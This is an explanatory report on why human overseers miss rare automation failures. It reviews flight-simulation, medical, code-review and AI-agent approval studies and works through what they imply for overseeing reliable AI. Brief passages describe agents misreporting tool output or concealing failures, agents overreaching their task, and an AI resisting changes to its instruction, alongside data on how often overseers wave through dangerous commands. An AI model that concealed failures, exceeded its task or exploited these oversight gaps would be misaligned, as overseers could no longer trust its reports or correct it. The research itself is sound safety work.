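Designers can have operators periodically do the automated task themselves, instead of trying to make them better monitors. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been missing too many failures did. For the remaining participants, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

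All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes caught significantly more in the remaining 40 minutes. Varying the automation's reliability has a similar benefit, but temporarily returning the task to operators does not require making the automation worse.

Manual work took up ten minutes in 90, or about 53 minutes at the same rate over an eight-hour shift. Operators might need much less than that, and the manual work would also help them keep some of the skill that Bainbridge feared they would lose.

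Handing the task back to the operator may work less well where the underlying faults are rare, as well as the automation's failures. In the simulation, a person monitoring by hand meets every malfunction, including those the automation would have corrected. Ten minutes of watching a real engine will usually reveal no faults, so the operator would practice looking without being reminded that there is something to find. The version that hands the task back only to poor monitors also requires the designer to know who is missing failures.

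Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tried to time the handover by measuring the operator's brain activity. Electrodes on the scalps of 40 students recorded brain waves in three frequency bands, and a computer combined them into an index of engagement:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta).

The computer updated the index every two seconds and, for half of the students, used it to switch the tracking task between automatic and manual. Each of the other students received the same sequence of switches as one student in the first group, regardless of their own state. All the students also managed fuel and watched for failures in an automated system.

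Timing the switches by brain activity made no significant difference to performance on any task, but it did improve situation awareness among students classed as prone to complacency on a questionnaire. In a second experiment, students could press a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds at a time. These students managed fuel worse than students who received the same switches without choosing them, and reported a higher workload.

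These results are compatible with the 1996 experiment. Bailey and colleagues returned the tracking task to their volunteers, while the 1996 volunteers took over the engine monitoring itself. Both of Bailey's groups also experienced the switches, so comparing the groups tested the timing of the switches and could have missed a benefit that both shared. The experiments suggest that a busy operator should not also have to decide when to use the automation.

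### Showing how sure the automation is

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 95 per cent of the time cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter blamed this for some of the trouble pilots have with decision aids. In their study, some pilots continually saw an icing aid's confidence level for its diagnosis, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those who saw the confidence levels had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that turned out to be wrong.

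Suppose an aid handles 100 cases and gets five wrong. It marks 90 cases as confident, of which 99 per cent are right, and ten as doubtful, of which 59 per cent are right. An operator who checks only the doubtful cases sees about 4.1 of the five errors, with a tenth of the effort of checking everything. By the rule for when a check is worth making, the operator may be right to leave the other 90 unchecked.

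The remaining 0.9 errors carry a reassuring label, so the operator is now less likely than before to find them. How many errors get that label depends on whether the aid's confidence falls when it is about to be wrong. An aid that receives believable but false data from a faulty sensor may stay just as confident. The operator also has to notice the signal, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* missed the letters "DR".

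To use a confidence display, an operator has to glance at it at each decision. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots flew a series of approaches in an experiment focused on icing, so they were watching for it. The study supports using such displays for decisions that come up often, but provides little evidence about a pilot who meets ice once in several years.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Designers can make the automation do less to limit the lumberjack effect, but then they lose some of its benefit. Wickens proposed a "free lunch", in which the automation would keep its high degree of autonomy and a transparent display would help the operator cope when it failed. By transparency he meant text or graphics that explain what the automation is doing and why, or a clear picture of the data it is using. Operators could see this while working or study it beforehand in training.

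His evidence came from Fitri Trapsilawati's research in Singapore on the aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. A radar screen shows traffic from above, so it is hard to see whether a recommended climb will take an aircraft into another's path. Half of the 48 participants also had a side view, which plotted altitude along the route and showed the recommended manoeuvre.

The side view improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the drop in performance when the aid first failed. People who had it were also better at answering questions about the traffic, such as the relative altitude of an aircraft. Wickens attributed their better handling of the failure to their better situation awareness.

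The result fits the proposal, but it may have a simpler cause. Controllers need altitude information to judge a climb whether or not a computer recommended it, so the side view may have helped by supplying missing traffic information, even if it gave no insight into the automation. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. With 24 people in each half of the sample and one first failure per person, a difference of 25 percentage points would amount to six people.

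Operators can miss a failure even when the evidence is on the screen, as Skitka's students did. The side view showed the recommended path and the other aircraft in one picture, so a controller could see a conflict without comparing two displays. In Wickens's terms, this reduced the effort of checking.

In a broader 2022 review of experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir likewise reported promising effects on situation awareness and performance without an increase in mental workload. This supports Wickens's hope that transparency has few drawbacks in routine use. It gives weaker support to his claim about failures, because a display can raise average performance without helping much on the one occasion when the automation is wrong. A direct test would compare several degrees of automation, each with and without the display, and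 measure how each participant responds to their first automation failure.

### Planting failures on purpose

Airport security services test screeners during ordinary work with software called threat image projection. It inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener is notified afterwards that it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats more often than they really occur and find out about each miss. Their employer can also measure how many of the test images they catch.

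Laboratory work on visual search gives some reason to expect that brief practice with frequent failures and full feedback would help operators catch rare ones. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and people went on reporting targets more readily when these became rare again and the feedback stopped. The targets appeared in only 1 or 2 per cent of pictures, so this is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on something fairly rare. However, the searchers worked without automation, and they missed fewer targets partly by accepting more false alarms.

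Planted failures also make it easier to hold operators accountable, because their detection rates can be measured sooner. With one planted failure per eight-hour shift, estimating an operator's detection rate takes about 770 hours of work, a tenth of the time needed with one real failure every 80 hours. If each planted failure occupies the operator for five minutes, planted failures take up about 1 per cent of working time, plus any time spent on extra false alarms.

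The rate at which operators catch planted failures is a good estimate of how often they would catch real ones only if the two are equally hard to notice. Trainers are likely to plant failures that are easy to imagine and simulate, and operators may learn to recognise them. The estimate also describes operators who are being tested, and may no longer hold if the tests stop.

Planting failures is dangerous on some equipment. A hospital can show a nurse a false reading on a display, but it cannot let a pump deliver the wrong dose to test whether staff notice. Even a harmless test can distract staff from a real emergency. An operator who has seen 50 planted failures and no real one may also mistake the first real one for a test, so the rules have to require the same response to both until someone confirms which it is.

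## What have studies found when people supervise modern AI?

People who supervise modern AI, such as doctors reading its advice or programmers approving its commands, often accept its mistakes. It is much less clear whether they accept a larger share of mistakes as the AI improves. To test that, researchers would have to vary the AI's reliability, keep its failures rare and measure how well people do the same work unaided. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 meet no more than one of these conditions.

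Many of these studies concern language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to questions. A wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so most of the models' failures come without warning.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and left the recommendations for the other half unaltered. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the participants consulted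 ChatGPT.

The physicians given error-free advice named the right diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, and those given some flawed advice did so in 76.1 per cent. Both figures cover all six cases, but the second group's advice was wrong in only three. If that group did as well as the first on the other three, it was right about 62 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong.

The trial had no group without AI, and its comparison group received correct advice, so the gap between the groups includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. The assistant was also wrong half the time, so we can learn little from the trial about how people supervise one that is nearly always right.

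In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues tried to build up trust before the errors began. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten films and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of films correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Unlike the 2004 mammogram study, this experiment had no readers working without suggestions, but the inexperienced readers' 60-point drop is hard to explain unless the wrong suggestions misled them.

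Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI's answer to each question, with the medical sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of their 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right after they saw the AI's answer, and 23 changed from right to wrong.

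The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, or one in eight. Physicians would therefore have scored 87.5 per cent by accepting every AI answer, better than they did using their own judgement. In 48 cases the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Errors were relatively easy to catch in this study because the physicians had already committed to an answer and had no other task competing for their attention.

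### Rare errors in lung pathology

The medical study whose conditions were closest to reliable automation had a more reassuring result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3 per cent. In 32 readings, pathologists were right without the AI but wrong with it, and they had adopted the AI's error in only 12 of these. So at most a tenth of the AI's errors misled a pathologist who would otherwise have been right.

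The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors. Some probably came on difficult samples that the pathologist also got wrong without the AI, and the trial did not count those as harm from the AI. The pathologists' bigger problem was ignoring correct advice. They gave 460 wrong diagnoses with the AI's help, but the AI was wrong only 120 times, so its prediction must have been correct in at least 340 of those cases.

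Pathologists also resisted most wrong advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, they moved from the right side of a 25 per cent threshold to the wrong side. In 29 assessments they moved from the wrong side to the right one, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled the pathologists.

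In real consultations, doctors may use AI output less. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. But this could happen whether doctors read its assessments carefully or ignored them.

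### Unaided skill after a period with AI

Bainbridge worried that people's skills would fade, leaving them less able to work without the machine. The best-known evidence on this from modern AI is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies but still did some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

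The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have caused some of the fall. With only 1,443 examinations, the plausible range for the fall is about two to ten percentage points. If the AI was the cause, the effect appeared much faster than Bainbridge's account of skills fading over years would suggest. The doctors may have lost a habit of searching, which could return quickly, rather than a skill. The study measured how well the doctors performed without AI after they had used it, so it cannot show whether they would notice a growth that the AI had missed.

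### Programmers reviewing AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague should review before merging it into the product. When AI writes the change, this reviewer is often the main human check on it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90 per cent of them. The researchers attributed a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to developers' use of AI, because other things at the company had also changed.

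The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

Workload explains these figures at least as well as trust in the AI does, so they don't show that reviewers grew complacent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and because there were more reviewers, people commented on more pull requests in total. They approved the rest of their extra load without comment. The company, not individual reviewers, also chose to send some changes through automated approval.

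The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and his co-authors took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A steady revert rate does not mean that reviewers missed no more defects than before, because somebody has to notice a defect before undoing the change. Roughly,

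revert rate = share of changes with a defect × share of defects noticed × share of noticed defects that lead to a revert.

If 4 per cent of changes have a defect, and developers notice half of the defects and revert half of those they notice, the revert rate is 1 per cent. If the share of defective changes then doubles to 8 per cent, and developers notice only a quarter of the defects but still revert half of those, the revert rate stays at 1 per cent. The number of unnoticed defects per 100 changes, however, rises from two to six.

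Developers can also repair a defect with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a fix in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. However, some defects take longer than two weeks to surface, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never cause an incident that anyone can trace to it.

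Other studies of code review have had mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds of pull request, so any loss of attention was not specific to AI.

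Some reviewers look harder at AI-written code. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI systems drew more comments on average than those from humans, although developers merged the AI pull requests faster. At the company He et al. studied, AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than similar changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them.

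All these studies count reviews and comments, so a comment on a variable's name counts as much as one that stops a security hole. To measure the detection rate, researchers would need to know which changes contained defects, for example by planting some.

### Approving an agent's commands

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs, edit files or send messages. Many coding agents prompt the user for permission before they act. A programmer may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day, nearly all of them for harmless commands.

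Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An outside vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for Anthropic to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent.

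Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The life-support experiment found no such effect, so this is some of the better evidence for learned carelessness, if the researchers chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared. If they did not, the late prompts may have gone mostly to testers who clicked fast enough to reach them.

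The test probably understates how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where losing a file would not have harmed them, and some may have assumed that a dangerous command was part of the exercise. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it published the result to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. Still, the true rate would have to be far higher than 13.6 per cent for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

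Anthropic's records of ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but nearly all the prompts are safe, so a person who read each one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. The company contrasts this with the agent's proposed plans, of which users reject 39 per cent. People may read plans more closely, but they also have more reasons to reject one, such as preferring a different approach. The clearest sign that actions go unread is that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

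Programmers give similar accounts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. In recollections published by the programmer Simon Willison, the product lead of Claude Code said she used to read every prompt "extremely carefully" and often refused, but delegated more as the models improved. She may have been right if later models made fewer mistakes.

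Users may not be able to tell from a permission prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a user who lets an agent run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains. These reports cannot show how often approval works, because people don't report the harm that careful review prevented.

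### What experienced users do differently

Experience makes users of Claude Code less likely to approve each action but more likely to interrupt, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from the user's instruction until it stops.)

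Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This would be a sensible way to divide attention by Moray and Inagaki's standard, because it saves effort on routine steps. The Decoder interpreted the same figures less generously in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, emphasising that these users "don't intervene much more often".

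Anthropic's figures do not show whether experienced users catch more mistakes. Users who have switched off approval prompts may interrupt the agent where they would once have refused an action at the prompt, and Anthropic did not count those refusals as interruptions. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had its own model sort the reasons, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent were because the user had already received enough help. People who found the agent disappointing may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

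### Which studies test the older finding

The table shows how the main studies compare with what a test of the older finding about reliability requires.

| People studied | Did researchers vary reliability? | Were failures rare? | Was there an unaided baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 physicians with ChatGPT | Only error-free against half wrong | No, 3 in 6 | No |
| 27 radiologists with simulated advice | No | No, 12 in 50 | No |
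| 46 physicians with cited answers | No | No, about 1 in 8 | Yes |
| Lung pathologists | No | Fairly, about 1 in 44 | Yes |
| 802 developers | No | Unknown | For reviews, but not for missed defects |
| 1,053 testers approving commands | No | Yes, once a session | No |
| Claude Code users | No | Unknown | No |

The trial with 44 physicians comes closest to varying reliability, but the error-free group had no errors to catch, so it has no detection rate to compare. The other studies test related claims. The medical studies show that wrong advice can mislead professionals, which Mosier and Skitka had already shown for older automation. The study of 802 developers found that review became less thorough as the workload grew, which resembles complacency but is not the same thing.

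The studies of lung pathologists and paid testers provide the best evidence on rare failures, and their results are very different. The pathologists' main task was to examine the tissue, which they would have had to do even without the AI. The testers were trying to finish a coding task that the prompts kept interrupting. This fits the evidence from the flight simulation that competing work matters a great deal. But the two studies also differ in the people, the stakes and the definition of a miss, so they cannot show that competing work caused the difference in results.

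### Explanations, confidence signals and pauses

An AI's explanation may not help people see when it is wrong, though developers often hope it will. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

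Citations similarly helped the dermatology physicians when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. When the physicians had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 77 per cent of cases if at least one citation seemed to support it, and in 34 per cent if none did. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

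The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously, because the AI was right on 92.9 per cent of questions where a majority of raters thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. But most raters saw support on four fifths of the questions, so about 11 of the AI's 24 wrong answers in this analysis came with apparent support. An overseer who checked only the answers without apparent support would have missed nearly half of the errors. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, and a physician whom the AI had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support in them.

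Showing physicians a signal of the AI's likely accuracy did improve their diagnostic reasoning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, and the researchers again planted errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, a numeric rating with a coloured traffic light, based on the judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

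The trial tested the two signals together, so its results don't show which one helped. The planted errors were also fairly easy for the traffic light to flag if they were of a kind that another language model would notice. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes in ordinary use, and the light would then be green when the physician needed a warning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The rule for a worthwhile check predicts the effect of extra work, which raises *c*, although the people who did that work were not the ones who would suffer from a wrong label.

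Designers can also force people to think before they see or accept the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested making people decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people least liked the designs that reduced it most. Whether the person or the AI went first made less difference in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Clinicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources in both cases, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either.

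Asking people to set rules for an AI agent in advance can make them block less of its overreach. In a randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents attempted actions that went beyond their task. People who had to approve each action allowed 40.3 per cent of these. Others first wrote their own policy on what the agent could do, then approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. Among the first 94 participants analysed, those with policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall. A prompt that has passed a person's own rules may look safer to them than it is. The agents overreached often, so the experiment does not show how people handle rare failures.

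## What do the findings predict for oversight of highly reliable AI?

The older findings predict that overseers will catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes as it becomes more reliable, at least when the mistakes are silent and the overseers have other work. Fewer mistakes may still get through in total. This matters because some people argue that developers don't need to build an AI perfectly if they can correct it later.

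### The case for correcting AI after release

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), the alignment researcher Seth Herd proposed giving an AI one goal, to do what a particular person tells it. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could learn almost any intellectual task. The person could question the AGI, stop it, and have engineers change its design if its answers were worrying. They could repeat this as it became more capable, so a rough first attempt could improve over time. An AGI that acted on its own idea of human values would not allow such corrections if its makers had got those values wrong.

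In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd listed "easing the need to get alignment right on the first real try" among the advantages of instruction-following, but he had become less confident that the approach would be easy. For example, an AI trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. He also thought that failing to follow even one instruction in a thousand was probably far too often.

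Herd's argument also assumes that AI would take months or years to go from nearly human to superhuman ability, and that a careful person would be in charge. He thought a language model's grasp of what people mean, which he put at over 90 per cent in 2024, might be good enough if that person were "really diligent" in asking questions and having the AI re-engineered.

### Correction needs someone to notice

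People can correct a mistake only if someone notices it. Herd's argument relies on diligence, but in the experiments on older machines, people with other work to do often failed to notice when a usually reliable machine went wrong.

This objection is weaker when an AI keeps making the same mistake. If an overseer has a chance *d* of noticing each instance, and the instances are independent, then

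chance of noticing at least one of *n* = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

An overseer who notices only 20 per cent of the instances of a recurring error has an 89 per cent chance of noticing at least one of ten. Developers can then search the records for the others and fix the cause. A detection rate much too low to protect each customer may therefore be high enough to correct the AI.

The formula does not help if the mistake does irreparable damage the first time. It also fails if every instance looks equally convincing, because the overseer will then miss them all for the same reason. For example, the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* all repeated the same error.

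### Four premises

To apply the older findings to AI, we need to accept four premises:

- Overseers check less as the AI becomes more reliable.
- The AI's mistakes are often silent.
- Overseers have other work.
- People delegate more to the AI as they come to trust it.

Most of the evidence for reduced checking comes from older machines. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites this research for the idea that people verify less as failures become rarer, but treats the idea as a hypothesis to test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), several people who had worked with an AI agent said they checked later tasks more carefully after seeing or learning of a failure. One had believed all three of their tasks went well until learning that one had failed. This supports the idea that failures make people check, but researchers have not yet measured how far checking falls when an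 AI's failures become very rare.

Records from ordinary use cannot show whether people intervene less because they check less or because there is less to correct. For example, Anthropic reported that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

There is better evidence that AI mistakes are often silent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that misrepresent what a software tool returned or write reports that conceal a failure. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a narrow task leave out safety-critical signals that they would otherwise report. It predicts that a doctor would not find the omitted signal on their own, but does not test this.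 The prediction is plausible because readers in the 2004 mammogram study overlooked cancers that the software had not marked. Many AI failures are obvious, however, such as a program that will not run.

An organisation can decide whether its overseers have other work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who use an agent have to pursue their own goal while approving its actions, judging its accuracy and foreseeing the consequences. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked less when time was short, when little seemed to be at stake, or when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. A company could instead employ people only to check, as some do in other industries, but it would lose part of the saving that made the AI attractive.

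People seem to delegate more over time, though trust is only one possible reason. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and Anthropic reported that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. People may write these rules because the approval prompts annoy them. People also appear to delegate more where mistakes are harder to spot. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

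### How reliable are AI agents now?

AI agents are not yet reliable enough on long tasks for the prediction to apply fully. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 simulated customer service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability, a score that combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little.

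For each task, the researchers calculated the share *p* of attempts that succeeded. They measured consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks. A model that always succeeds at a task, or always fails, scores 1. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Every model had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

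An overseer could manage with an unreliable agent if the agent's confidence showed which results to check. Newer models are better calibrated, which means their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. But a model that stated 80 per cent confidence in every answer, and was right 80 per cent of the time, would be perfectly calibrated and its confidence would not help an overseer find its mistakes. Newer models had generally become better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures on the customer service tasks, but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the latest were worse.

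These results come from two sets of tasks, each run with one software set-up, and developers have since released newer models. The results still suggest that an overseer who judges finished tasks will see many failures.

Someone who approves an AI agent's individual steps may see very few failures. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, one step in 1,000 goes wrong, and any wrong step spoils the result. About 18 per cent of tasks will then fail (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). A person approving steps sees one failure in every 1,000 decisions, while a person judging finished tasks sees one in every five or six. The older findings on rare automation failures therefore already apply to permission prompts, and will apply to whole tasks if agents become much better at them. They also suggest that people would stay more alert judging finished work, but checking only finished work is safe only if people can recognise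 a spoiled result and undo it.

Rabanser and colleagues describe a person who reviews an AI's output before it takes effect as a "reliability backstop". They note that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Relying on a reviewer is reasonable at that success rate, because the reviewer finds something wrong in one task out of ten. At 99.9 per cent, only one task in a thousand contains an error, and the reviewer may have stopped looking for them.

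### A worked case

Suppose an AI agent carries out 2,000 actions a week for a company, and one person oversees it. The developers then release a version that fails a tenth as often, and the overseer becomes less watchful. Later, the company gives the agent ten times as much work. The detection rates in this table are invented, because nobody has measured them for this kind of job.

| | Original agent | Better agent | Better agent with more work |
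|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a week | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failures a week | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Share caught | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Failures caught | 12 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Failures missed | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |

The better agent is safer as long as it does the same amount of work, even though the overseer catches a much smaller share of its failures. It is no longer safer if the company gives it more than five times as much work.

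The last column may be optimistic, because an overseer working a 40-hour week has 72 seconds for each of 2,000 actions but only about seven seconds for each of 20,000. However, someone who notices four failures a week may stay more alert than someone who notices one every two and a half weeks. The experiments on older machines generally cannot separate the effect of failures per action from the effect of failures per hour, because volunteers who faced more failures per action also faced more per hour.

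The totals also count every failure equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose one of the original agent's 20 weekly failures is serious and the developers have fixed only harmless ones, so the better agent still has one serious failure a week. The overseer now misses 80 per cent of serious failures instead of 40 per cent, so the number missed doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 a week, even though the total number of missed failures falls by four fifths.

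The better agent is also harder to correct, because its developers receive fewer failure reports. The original agent's overseer could report 12 failures a week, while the better agent's overseer finds about 20 a year. If the developers assume that no report means no failure, they will underestimate the better agent's failure rate by a factor of five.

### Reasons to expect better oversight of AI

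An AI's work can leave a full record, whereas volunteers in the flight simulation had no record of the faults they missed. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes that security teams keep a record, for later audit, of every case the automation handled alone, and that the system regularly force a person to review a sample.

Auditors can take their time, but the failures are still rare. If they checked a random 5 per cent of the 20,000 actions in the worked case, they would review 1,000 actions to find one failure on average. They also need a record of what the agent did, not just its own account, because Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning an AI gives can differ from what produced its actions.

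Audits come too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. There may be few enough of these for a person to check each one. Anthropic examined about a million actions by agents built on its models and found that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, 160 of the 20,000 weekly actions would be irreversible, and checking each for five minutes would take a person about 13 hours. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, though, and could not follow how separate actions combined. For example, deleting one of two backups may look harmless, but a later action could delete the other.

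Automated checkers can also share the work. Anthropic showed dangerous commands to paid testers, who refused 13.6 per cent of them. An automated check that it ran on the same commands blocked 89 per cent and did equally well early and late in a session. The gap is large even allowing for the artificial test.

More worryingly, the testers were worst at catching the commands that the automated check missed. They refused only six of these 116 commands, or about 5 per cent. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

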